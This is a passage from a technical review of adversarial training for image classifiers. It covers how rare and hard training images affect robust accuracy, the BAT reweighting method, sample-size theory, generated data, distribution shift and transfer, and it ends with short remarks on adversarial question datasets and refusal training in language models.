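Even when the network recognises an atypical test image, an attack succeeds about three times in four. Continuing training from the most robust checkpoint to the most accurate one added 10.6 points of clean accuracy on atypical images but only 0.6 points of robust accuracy. Meanwhile, robust accuracy on typical images fell by 8 points.

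Robust accuracy on the atypical test set was already near 10% before the network had fitted most of the atypical training images, so this small amount of robustness probably comes from what the network learned from other training images. These figures do not show that the atypical training images contribute nothing to robustness on similar test images. Showing that would require training a second network without them and testing it on the same atypical test set.

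### What atypical images cost typical ones

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues kept all the typical training images and added 0%, 20% or 100% of the atypical ones. A ResNet-18 trained without atypical images ended with 92% clean accuracy and 52% robust accuracy on the typical test images. With all the atypical images included, the figures were 85% and 44%. Adding CIFAR-100's roughly 20,000 atypical training images therefore made the results worse, although extra data normally helps.

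Ordinary training did not show this effect. Including all the atypical images slightly raised its accuracy on typical CIFAR-100 images. Xu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that are meaningful to people, so training on the plate that looks like an apple is more likely to make it confuse the two classes.

They also looked for this blurring of classes in the network's internal representations. The average cosine distance between typical images of different classes was 0.66 without atypical images and 0.59 with all of them. They took this drop to mean that the classes had moved closer together. However, the formula in their paper is for cosine similarity, where a lower value means the classes are further apart. Their interpretation is right only if the formula is a misprint and the numbers are distances.

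The harm also depends on when training stops. The network in the table above trained on every atypical image, yet at its most robust checkpoint it had 59.0% robust accuracy on typical images. The other network, trained without atypical images, had 52% at the end of training. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different schedules and probably different sets of images. But it suggests that stopping early preserves robust accuracy on typical images at least as well as removing all the atypical ones, which fits the evidence from Liu and colleagues that the harm comes from fitting hard images late in training.

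But if training stops early, the network never learns most of the atypical images. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy on atypical test images was then 29.5% instead of 40.1%.

### Benign Adversarial Training

Xu and colleagues designed Benign Adversarial Training (BAT) to avoid this choice. It tries to keep the atypical images that help and to weaken those that resemble another class. For each perturbed training image, BAT calculates a poisoning score q, which is the highest probability that the network gives to any wrong class. The weight of the image in the loss is then

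$$w=\begin{cases}e^{-\alpha q}&\text{if the image is atypical and the network misclassifies it under attack}\\1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With α = 1, an image of a plate that the network classifies as an apple with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.41, and an image of an ostrich that it classifies as a deer with probability 0.4 gets 0.67. With α = 2, the weights are 0.17 and 0.45. BAT therefore also reduces the influence of useful rare images, though by less. These images regain their full weight once the network classifies them correctly under attack.

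BAT also adds a second loss term, for typical images only, that rewards the network for giving images of the same class similar internal representations and images of different classes dissimilar ones. Xu and colleagues included it because atypical images are not the only cause of robust overfitting. Late in training, robust accuracy on typical images fell slightly even when they had removed every atypical image.

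The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Atypical images, clean | Atypical images, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, most robust checkpoint | 56.9% | 27.4% | 23.6% | 29.5% | 7.7% |
| Plain training, most accurate checkpoint | 57.8% | 21.9% | 20.2% | 40.1% | 8.3% |
| TRADES | 56.6% | 26.9% | 23.9% | 37.3% | 10.9% |
| MART | 51.8% | 30.4% | 24.4% | 25.3% | 10.1% |
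| GAIRAT | 58.2% | 27.8% | 23.8% | 31.6% | 8.2% |
| BAT, α = 1 | 59.5% | 27.3% | 24.3% | 36.3% | 8.7% |
| BAT, α = 2 | 59.3% | 27.4% | 24.0% | 33.1% | 7.4% |

BAT with α = 1 was 2.6 points more accurate on clean images and 0.7 points more accurate under AutoAttack than the most robust checkpoint of plain training. It learned many more of the atypical images without losing robustness on typical ones, but the atypical images did not become robust. No method in the table exceeded 11% robust accuracy on them, including MART and GAIRAT, which put extra weight on hard images.

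In Xu and colleagues' results, GAIRAT does not show the large losses under AutoAttack that Gao and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues chose checkpoints as each method's original paper recommends, so the GAIRAT checkpoint may date from soon after the burn-in period, before the method's example weighting had much effect.

The gains look larger on a wide network, where BAT reached 62.0% clean accuracy and 24.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.7% and 22.5% for plain training. But the paper gives the same figures for the plain network's most robust and most accurate checkpoints. Those figures are also close to the accuracy reported for the end of training, and they would make the wide network less robust than the small one. The baseline may therefore be a late checkpoint that had already overfitted, which would exaggerate BAT's advantage.

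On 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, BAT with α = 2 raised clean accuracy from 56.3% to 59.4% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.8% to 32.4%. MART reached 56.2% clean accuracy and 32.0% under AutoAttack. Some networks in these tests did slightly better under AutoAttack than under the CW attack, which is normally weaker, so a difference of half a point means little.

### Why robustness needs more examples

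In Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, a simple model shows how a single example can be enough for accuracy and far too few for robustness. It has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example is

$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma z$$

where θ is a list of d numbers with an average size of about 1, z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, and σ sets the amount of noise. The learner averages yx over its n training examples and uses the result, w, as the weights of a linear classifier. The noise can be large, up to a constant times d^(1/4), because a new example has d features and the small signals in them add up.

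Schmidt and colleagues prove that one training example is then enough for a clean error of at most 1%. If an attacker can change each feature by ε, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for a robust error of at most 1%, though one example still suffices when ε is very small. They also prove that this increase is almost unavoidable, because every learning algorithm has a robust error close to one half with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples. Reweighting the training examples could not get round that limit in this model.

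The reason is that errors in w do little harm on clean examples, but an attacker can exploit them. On a new clean example, the errors in different features mostly cancel out, because the noise in that example is unrelated to them. An attacker who knows w can choose the direction of every change so that all the errors count against the classifier. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

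One example has 10,000 features with a signal of 1 each, noise with a standard deviation of 5, and ε = 0.25. A classifier that knew θ exactly would make almost no errors, even under attack. A classifier that learns from examples performs roughly as follows.

| Training examples | Clean error | Average score before the attack | Reduction from the attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.01% | 10,000 | 10,200 | 53% |
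| 2 | Below 0.01% | 10,000 | 7,300 | 7% |
| 4 | Below 0.01% | 10,000 | 5,400 | 0.03% |

Three extra examples are enough here, but the number given by the formula quadruples if the budget ε doubles or the number of features increases 16-fold.

Xu and colleagues use this result to explain their own. The one or two ostriches in a training set are like the data for a separate learning problem. They are enough for the network to recognise some new ostriches, but too few for it to resist attacks on them. The images themselves need not be unusual. In the Gaussian model, all examples are equally typical and correctly labelled, and the network fails only because it has too few.

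The comparison is loose, because a network also learns about feathers and beaks from images of other birds. Robust features learned this way could reduce the number of ostrich images it needs, whereas the lower bound assumes a learner that starts with no such knowledge. Such shared features may explain the roughly 10% robust accuracy on atypical test images.

The harm from rarity also depends on the type of data. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues give every feature a value of +1 or −1, much like the black and white pixels of handwritten digits. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for accuracy, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 removes any small perturbation, so it needs no extra examples for robustness. This may be why robust accuracy on handwritten digits is almost the same for test images as for training images, while Schmidt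 and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, under attack, classified almost all of its training images correctly but only 47% of test images.

### When adversarial training does worse than ordinary training

With very few examples, adversarial training can leave a network less robust than ordinary training does. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for a linear classifier with more features than training examples. One feature is +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the rest are noise. The attacker can change only the informative feature, and by less than r/2, so the correct answer never changes.

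The noise features are useless on new examples, but a classifier can use them to separate a small training set, because in many dimensions a few random points are always far apart. Adversarial training moves every training example closer to the true boundary, which makes the informative feature look weaker. The classifier with the largest margin then relies less on that feature and more on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, its robust error is roughly

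$$F\!\left(-\Big(\frac r2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}}\Big)\Big(\frac r2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}\right)$$

where F(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than a, as before. The error rises with the training budget, whatever the budget in testing.

With r = 12, 1,000 features, 50 training examples and a test budget of 4.5, ordinary training gives a robust error of about 2%, while adversarial training with the same budget gives about 31%. With 500 examples, the error after adversarial training falls to about 6%, so more data reduces the harm from adversarial training.

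Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in images. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and a lower one on large subsets, when the attacker could place a black 2-by-2-pixel square anywhere in the picture. On pictures of land birds and water birds, with an attacker who could brighten or darken the bird, adversarial training did harm with fewer than 200 training images and helped with more. In a test with 20 images, the network changed its answers under attack slightly less often, but it made so many more mistakes on unattacked images that its overall robustness declined. Stopping training early did not prevent this.

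These attacks visibly remove information about the object, whereas the perturbations in most studies on hard examples spread small changes over the whole image. The evidence therefore supports only an analogy with rare subtypes in CIFAR-100. Xu and colleagues' results do not show that adversarial training makes atypical images less robust than ordinary training does. Ordinary networks have almost no defence against PGD, so 10% is probably an improvement. The analogy is useful for its mechanism. If an attack hides most of what distinguishes an ostrich and the training data contain only one ostrich, the network can still fit that image by using details that no other ostrich shares.

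### Rare images, mislabelled images and small classes

If a shortage of neighbours is the problem, it matters why an image has few of them. In their survey of memorisation research, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) distinguish three cases: a class with few images, an atypical image within a class, and an image with a wrong label or corrupted content. They criticise existing work for treating atypical images the same as mislabelled or corrupted ones. More examples of the same kind would help with an atypical image such as an ostrich, but more mislabelled ships would make the network worse.

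The survey also describes an earlier proposal for telling valid rare images from outliers. The proposal treats rare images as valid if they lose little accuracy under attack and get similar predictions from different networks. The first criterion is doubtful because atypical test images in CIFAR-100 lost about three-quarters of their accuracy under attack, although the dataset has few wrong labels. If the sample-size explanation is right, valid rare images should lose accuracy in this way. An image's vulnerability to attack may therefore be a better indicator of how many neighbours it has than of whether its label is right.

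### Fine-tuning on extra images

The simplest way to give rare images more neighbours is to collect more data. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Examples on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, the journal version of their paper, Liu and colleagues tested how a network should treat the hard images in this extra data. They took networks that had completed adversarial training and trained them further on extra images for one or five passes. They used the settings of Carmon and colleagues, except for a low, fixed learning rate. Carmon and colleagues' method gives unlabelled images pseudo-labels, which are labels predicted by a trained network.

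They compared plain fine-tuning with two modified versions. One gives hard images smaller weights, as in their fast-training experiments, and the other adds the KL term from TRADES. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and about 5/255 on SVHN.

| Treatment | CIFAR-10, 1 pass | CIFAR-10, 5 passes | SVHN, 1 pass | SVHN, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
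| Before fine-tuning | 52.01% | 52.01% | 67.77% | 67.77% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.11% | 55.49% | 70.81% | 72.18% |
| Smaller weights for hard images | 54.69% | 56.41% | 70.83% | 72.72% |
| KL term | 54.73% | 56.55% | 72.29% | 73.17% |
| Both | 54.69% | 56.99% | 72.53% | 73.35% |

After five passes on CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning had added 3.5 points, and the two changes together had added another 1.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra training and data rather than from how the network treated hard images. Gowal and colleagues got a larger gain from 500,000 extra images, which suggests that extra data can help even more.

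Liu and colleagues attribute the whole 1.5-point gain to avoiding hard images, but only the weights are a direct test of this, and alone they added 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on SVHN. The KL term applies to every image and also improves robustness in ordinary TRADES training. Liu and colleagues argue that it gives hard images an easier target, because the network often misclassifies both versions of such an image and the term only penalizes differences between the two outputs. They may be right, but the table does not show how much of the gain comes from this effect rather than the term's general benefit.

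Wrong pseudo-labels could also explain the gain from the weights. When the network gives an extra image's label a low probability, the image may be rare or the label may be wrong. A smaller weight limits the damage from wrong labels, and this could outweigh the loss of some useful rare images. Checking a sample of the low-weight images by hand would show whether rare images or wrong labels are more common among them.

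Liu and colleagues found that hard images still helped when training stopped early, so they conclude that training needs to use these images adaptively rather than discard them altogether.

### Generated images and their quality

Image generators can supply far more data than anyone could collect. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how much this extra data helps on CIFAR-10. They trained wide networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, showing each network nearly every image only once. They used the TRADES loss and ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

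Their seven sets of images differed in quality, which they measured by Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means that the two are more alike. The sets ranged from 35.5 to 1.65. One of their formulas for the loss under attack simplifies to

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{v}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{u}$$

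Here N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the training set grows, and the third does not shrink with either. Poor image quality raises the third term, so a network trained on unlimited poor images would still have a higher loss than one trained on unlimited good images.

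The quality of generated images also affects how best to use extra computing power. With the worst images, ten times as much computation should go into a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images. With images from one of the better generators, the factors are 3.6 and 2.7. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise takes these results to mean that low-quality data limits the benefits of scale.

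The best network trained on 300 million generated images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from the previous high of 71% on the RobustBench leaderboard. The original CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44% on the same test, so larger networks, better training and more data have together raised accuracy under attack much more than any treatment of hard images in the original 50,000.

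The formula describes a set of images only by its size and overall quality, not by how hard the images are. But the benefit for rare images depends on what the generator produces. If one bird in 5,000 is an ostrich, 30 million generated birds should include about 6,000 ostriches, and ostriches would no longer be rare in the sense relevant to Schmidt and colleagues' theorem. But a generator whose training data included only one ostrich may produce copies of it, or no ostriches at all. Li and colleagues note that image generators sometimes reproduce their training images. FID would be nearly the same whether the set contained 6,000 varied ostriches, copies of one, or none, because so few images hardly affect the statistics of the whole set.

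An experiment could settle this by adding generated images that resemble the atypical training images in one run and the typical ones in another, with the same number and quality of images in both. If the sample-size explanation is right, robust accuracy on atypical test images should rise well above 10% in the first run.

### Errors that people also make

More data cannot remove every error. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computing power. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used.

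To find out why accuracy should level off there, they showed people the images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked test images no longer fit their original label. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one attacked picture of a horse. Human accuracy on attacked images would therefore also be around 90%. The network got 26% of attacked images wrong, so up to two-fifths of its errors may be on images that people misread too.

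This estimate applies to attacks on one very robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that perturbations fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. Most studies of hard examples used weaker networks, so the share of images that fool people was probably lower in those studies. If that share rises with robustness, the standard test will understate how close the best networks have come to human performance.

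The finding is also relevant to training, because the attack has the same budget there. It supports Dong and colleagues' argument that a correct label can become a poor target under attack, as with a cat that already looks like a dog. More photographs could make ostriches robust but would not solve the problem with such cats, because the attack can change what the picture shows.

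## Whether the link holds under changed data and in other tasks

Removing the hardest training images or softening their labels has raised robust accuracy on several datasets besides CIFAR-10. This does not show that robustness carries over to changed images or new tasks, or that the images that are hard in one setting determine a network's robustness in another. Typical CIFAR-10 networks lose about two-fifths of their robust accuracy when the test images come from another source or contain noise, blur or fog. Difficulty rankings from Liu and colleagues suggest that hardness under attack is a poor guide to hardness under other kinds of change.

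### Repeating the experiments on other datasets

The table lists four findings about hard images and the datasets other than CIFAR-10 on which researchers tested them.

| Finding | Study | Dataset | Network and budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on only the hardest images gives almost no robustness | Liu and colleagues | SVHN | ResNet-18, about 5/255 | Same as on CIFAR-10 |
| Removing the hardest 10% raises robust accuracy | Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-100, SVHN, STL-10 | Wide, 8/255 | Gains of 0 to 5.7 points |
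| Softening labels in proportion to difficulty raises robust accuracy | Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-100, SVHN, STL-10 | Wide, 8/255 | Gains of 1.6 to 6.8 points |
| Networks learn to recognise rare images but not to defend them | Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 and wide, 8/255 (CIFAR-100) | Same pattern on both |

Liu and colleagues also used SVHN to repeat their test of adding harder images to an easy training set. As on CIFAR-10, adding these images improved the network when they chose the checkpoint using held-out data, but not always when they used the network from the end of training.

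None of these experiments used the full ImageNet dataset. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on it, but they did not separate the images by difficulty, so their result does not show whether hard examples caused the overfitting.

Methods that emphasise hard images have less consistent results across datasets. GAIRAT lost accuracy under AutoAttack on SVHN but not on CIFAR-100, and HAM helped the weakest class far more on SVHN than on CIFAR-100.

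Lee and colleagues report the most detailed results because they tested each treatment with both PGD training and TRADES. The figures below are robust accuracies under A³ at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and training method | All images | Hardest 10% removed | Labels softened by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 51.8% | 52.6% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.1% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
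| CIFAR-100, PGD | 27.4% | 28.1% | 29.3% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.1% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| SVHN, PGD | 35.2% | 40.9% | 42.0% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 47.5% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| STL-10, PGD | 33.1% | 33.2% | 34.8% |
| STL-10, TRADES | 33.2% | 34.9% | 36.1% |

The large gain on SVHN is probably due largely to a poor baseline. Plain PGD training was 12 points worse than TRADES there, and removing hard images recovered less than half of that gap. Removing them with TRADES added only 0.3 points. On STL-10, by contrast, removing hard images did not improve PGD training but added 1.7 points with TRADES. The size of the effect therefore depends on the training method as much as on the dataset.

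Removal lowered clean accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. It raised accuracy under ordinary PGD in only four of them, so someone who tested with PGD alone might have concluded that removal does nothing.

Softening labels is more dependable than removal. It raised accuracy under A³ in every row, and on CIFAR-10 it also helped at smaller budgets, by 1.0 to 2.0 points at 4/255 and 0.5 to 1.5 points at 2/255. With TRADES, removal slightly lowered robust accuracy at both budgets. Softening also raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point with three other training methods, including MART, which puts extra weight on hard images. Any benefit from that weighting therefore does not seem to depend on fully confident labels.

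Lee and colleagues also repeated Liu and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 itself, with a wide network and a different measure of difficulty. They trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest images or only the 10,000 hardest.

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

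This version removes one weakness of the original, which trained the ordinary and adversarial networks on different hard images. Lee and colleagues appear to have used the same 10,000 images for both. Ordinary training on these images worked almost as well as ordinary training on the easiest ones, but adversarial training on them was nearly useless against attacks. A mismatch between hard training images and easier test images can't explain that difference on its own.

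Differences between the datasets may explain some of the uneven gains. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (Sun, Zhu and Lin, 2019), normally trained networks became easier to attack as the number of classes grew. As image size increased, the networks became more robust at first, then less robust. A perturbation budget of 8/255 may therefore be a harder test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on SVHN, which has ten.

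The evidence is indirect, since Sun and colleagues did not use adversarial training or measure the hardness of individual images. Some of their attacks may also have been weak. They found that gradients vanished as training data grew and the networks became more confident. They took this as a sign of real robustness, but vanishing gradients can also make PGD fail.

### Robust networks on changed images

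*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) separates two kinds of robustness: resistance to adversarial perturbations, and accuracy on images that show the same kind of object in a new context, such as a sketch instead of a photograph. A network can have one without the other. For example, CARD-Deck, which led a public ranking for accuracy on corrupted images, classified 83.5% of changed CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 0.5% of them under attack.

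That result comes from *OODRobustBench*, in which Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined the two tests by attacking networks on changed images. They evaluated 706 networks, 187 of them from other researchers. For each original dataset, they used four alternative collections with the same classes, plus 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. They gave the collections and the corruptions equal weight in the average. AutoAttack would have been too slow for so many tests, so they used MM5, which is about 32 times faster and gives similar results.

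Average robust accuracy fell by 18 points on changed versions of CIFAR-10 and by 27 on changed versions of ImageNet. Some changes lowered it far more than others. On CIFAR-10, fog reduced it by 30 points and altered contrast by 32.

The benchmark also includes six attacks that the networks had not trained against. The next table gives robust accuracy for five CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Original test images | Changed images | Unseen attacks |
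|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, the most robust | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| MART | 56.7% | 35.5% | 32.6% |
| Plain training (Rice and colleagues) | 53.5% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| Fast training | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% |

On changed images, BDM, the more robust network, loses 26 points of robust accuracy and the fast-trained network loses 18. This fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that more robust networks lose more robustness under these shifts, and that progress on the original test brings diminishing returns. But the two networks lose nearly the same proportion of their robust accuracy. BDM keeps 63% and the fast-trained network keeps 58%.

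Changed images are harder to recognise even without an attack, but that accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy under attack. About 76% of BDM's correct answers withstand the attack on the original test images, compared with about 58% on the changed ones. Xu and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern for rare images in CIFAR-100. A foggy ship, like an ostrich, may have too few similar training images for the network to learn to defend it. But Li and colleagues report averages over whole test sets, so their figures cannot show which images lose their robustness.

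For most kinds of change, a straight line predicts a network's robust accuracy on changed images from its robust accuracy on the original ones, with an R² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). The fit is weaker for noise, fog and contrast. One method, HAT, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, while the average loss was 9. An earlier analysis by RobustBench found a linear trend for only three kinds of change and 39 networks, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) on the benchmark's project page.

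If the linear trend continued, current methods could reach at most 66% robustness on changed versions of CIFAR-10 and 43% on changed versions of ImageNet, even with perfect robustness on the original images. On ImageNet images with fog, robustness rises by only about one point for every ten points gained on the original test.

Robustness to unseen attacks depends on how similar they are to the training attack. Robust accuracy under one limit on pixel changes predicts robust accuracy under a larger limit or a different norm fairly well. It barely predicts resistance to StAdv, which shifts parts of the image instead of changing pixel values, or to LPA, which limits how much the image changes as measured by a neural network.

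### Carrying robustness over to a new task

A new task may have different classes, so the network needs at least a new final layer. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, tested whether the other layers could provide the robustness. They froze all but the last layer of an adversarially trained network and trained that layer on unperturbed images from the new task. They then attacked the resulting network with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255.

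| Adversarial training on | New last layer for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | None (original network) | 59.9% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.6% | 11.6% |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The same classes | 65.0% | 25.2% |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The other classes | 58.5% | 15.9% |

When the frozen layers came from ordinary training, robust accuracy was zero in every case. The new layer never trained on perturbed images, so the robustness in the table comes from the frozen layers.

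The last two rows show the loss most clearly because only the classes differ. Clean accuracy was 6.5 points lower on the new classes, and robust accuracy was 9.3 points lower. Under attack, 39% of correct answers stayed correct on the old classes and 27% on the new ones, so robustness carried over less well than clean accuracy did.

Starting from ImageNet gave a more accurate network. With a budget of 5/255, a transferred CIFAR-10 classifier reached 88.3% clean and 22.7% robust accuracy, close to the ImageNet network's 27% robust accuracy. But adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10 reached 53.1% robust accuracy with the same architecture. Transfer is more useful when the new task has little data. With very few images per class, Shafahi and colleagues got better clean and robust accuracy by keeping the transferred layers frozen than by adversarial training on the new task, but with more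 images, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust.

Retraining the whole network on clean images destroys nearly all the robustness. To limit this, they added a penalty for moving away from the robust network's internal representation:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\; L\big(z_\theta(x),\,y;\,w\big)+\lambda_d\,\big\|z_\theta(x)-z_{\theta^*}(x)\big\|_2$$

Here z is the output of the second-to-last layer, θ* is the weights of the original robust network, θ is the weights during retraining, and w is the weights of the new last layer. When the network was transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a negligible penalty gave 89.1% clean and 0.6% robust accuracy. With λ_d = 0.005, clean accuracy was 79.4% and robust accuracy was 17.6%, making the network as robust as the frozen one and seven points more accurate on clean images.

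These results rest on fairly weak attacks, which can overstate robustness. In one of the paper's experiments, adding five hidden layers to an ordinary ImageNet network seemed to give it 6.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD, but the CW attack reduced this to zero. The networks with robust frozen layers did withstand CW.

Shafahi and colleagues did not record which images were hard in either task. They could not have measured hardness under attack while training the last layer, because that step used no attack. Any effect of hard examples would have to come from the original adversarial training, and Shafahi and colleagues did not vary the images used there.

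### Whether hardness in one setting predicts robustness in another

Liu and colleagues made the closest comparison. They trained ordinary networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and ranked the test images by difficulty, measured as average loss, under each of 18 corruptions. They then measured the distance between these rankings and the ranking under PGD. Two unrelated rankings would be about 0.33 apart.

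The distance ranged from 0.187 for altered brightness to 0.308 for altered contrast, with an average of 0.255. An image's difficulty under attack is therefore weakly related to its difficulty under a typical corruption and almost unrelated to its difficulty under the corruptions with the largest distances. Difficulty on clean images predicted difficulty under corruption slightly better, with an average distance of 0.243 and a smaller distance for 13 of the 18 corruptions.

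This comparison does not fully answer the question. Liu and colleagues measured ordinary difficulty on the corrupted images, not robustness, because they did not attack those images. They also ranked test images, whereas the dispute about hard examples concerns training images.

Hardness carries over better between two ways of training on the same images. When Lee and colleagues softened labels using consistency scores from ordinary training, they got about half the gain they got from their own difficulty measure, both in PGD training (1.1 points versus 2.2) and in TRADES (0.6 versus 1.1). A ranking can therefore be useful in a new setting even when it only roughly matches the ideal one.

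The OODRobustBench results allow another indirect comparison of training methods that treat hard images differently. MART, which gives hard images extra weight, keeps 63% of its robust accuracy on changed images, while TRADES and plain training both keep 60%. The difference is small and the networks differ in architecture, so this is weak evidence about the effect of hard images.

Against unseen attacks, MMA did 10.7 points better than the linear trend predicts. Leaving misclassified images unperturbed, as MMA does, therefore does not rule out broad robustness. But the good result may come as much or more from MMA's varied perturbation budgets, which expose the network to larger perturbations than a fixed budget does.

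Researchers could test this directly with existing methods by removing the hardest images from CIFAR-10, training as usual, and attacking the network on changed images. In the table of five networks above, each extra point on the original test is associated with about 0.7 extra points on changed images. Lee and colleagues gained 1.6 points on the original test by removing the hardest fifth, so that trend implies a gain of about 1.1 points on changed images. A clearly smaller gain would suggest that the network needed some of the removed images to handle unfamiliar data, as it might need a photo of an ostrich to recognise a drawing of one. To test transfer to another task, researchers could remove hard images before the adversarial training on the first task and leave the second task unchanged.

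### Hard triplets in metric learning

Deep metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, for example so that a search engine can find other photographs of the same product. Training often uses triplets, which consist of an anchor image a, a positive image p of the same class, and a negative image n of another class. The usual loss is

$$L=\max\big(0,\;d(a,p)-d(a,n)+\gamma\big)$$

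where d is the distance between two images in the network's output space and γ is a margin. A triplet is hard if the anchor is closer to the negative than to the positive. Hardness therefore belongs to a combination of three images, and the same photograph can appear in both easy and hard triplets.

Very hard triplets can make training collapse, so that the network maps every image to the same point. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and an attack produces a triplet whose anchor is 0.9 from the positive and 0.5 from the negative, for a loss of 0.6. If the network collapses, both distances are zero and the loss is 0.2 for every triplet, whatever the attacker does. Collapse therefore lowers the average loss whenever that average exceeds the margin, even though it makes the network useless. Hardness Manipulation, a training method from 2022, avoids this by limiting how hard the attack can make a triplet.

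Similarly, a classifier with ten classes can give each one a probability of 0.1 and have a loss of 2.3 on every image, attacked or not. This may partly explain why networks trained on only the hardest CIFAR-10 images stay close to chance, and why some small networks in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues gave every image the same class. In both settings, training may need a limit on difficulty to make any progress. Whether fitting hard examples late in training does harm is a separate question.

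### Questions that fool a language model

In language research, "adversarial" data often means questions that people wrote or selected because a model answered them wrongly. Suppose a model reads an article and correctly answers "When did the bridge open?" An annotator then asks "How many years after the tunnel did the bridge open?" The model gets this wrong, so the second question goes into the adversarial dataset.

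The two questions have different answers, and no budget limits how much they differ, because the annotator was free to write anything. PGD keeps the label and stays within a budget, so its result applies, if only approximately, to every permitted change to an image. A collection of questions that fooled a model gives no information about how the model handles small changes to any one of them.

Such questions are closer to the misclassified examples in MART, because a model's errors determine which ones count as hard. Unlike PGD perturbations, they stay the same throughout training. Training on them can show whether a model learns to answer hard questions, but a gain on similar questions is not evidence of robustness to bounded perturbations. A closer equivalent to PGD training would define a fixed set of edits that preserve the answer, such as replacing up to three words with synonyms, and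 train on the edit that raises the loss most.

The same distinction applies to language models that learn to refuse harmful requests. A harmful prompt that a model failed to refuse despite its training is a hard example in the sense that the model has already got it wrong. To test whether such prompts matter more than others, an experiment would have to vary the difficulty of the training prompts but not their number or subjects, then compare how often the models refuse new harmful requests and how often they wrongly refuse harmless ones.
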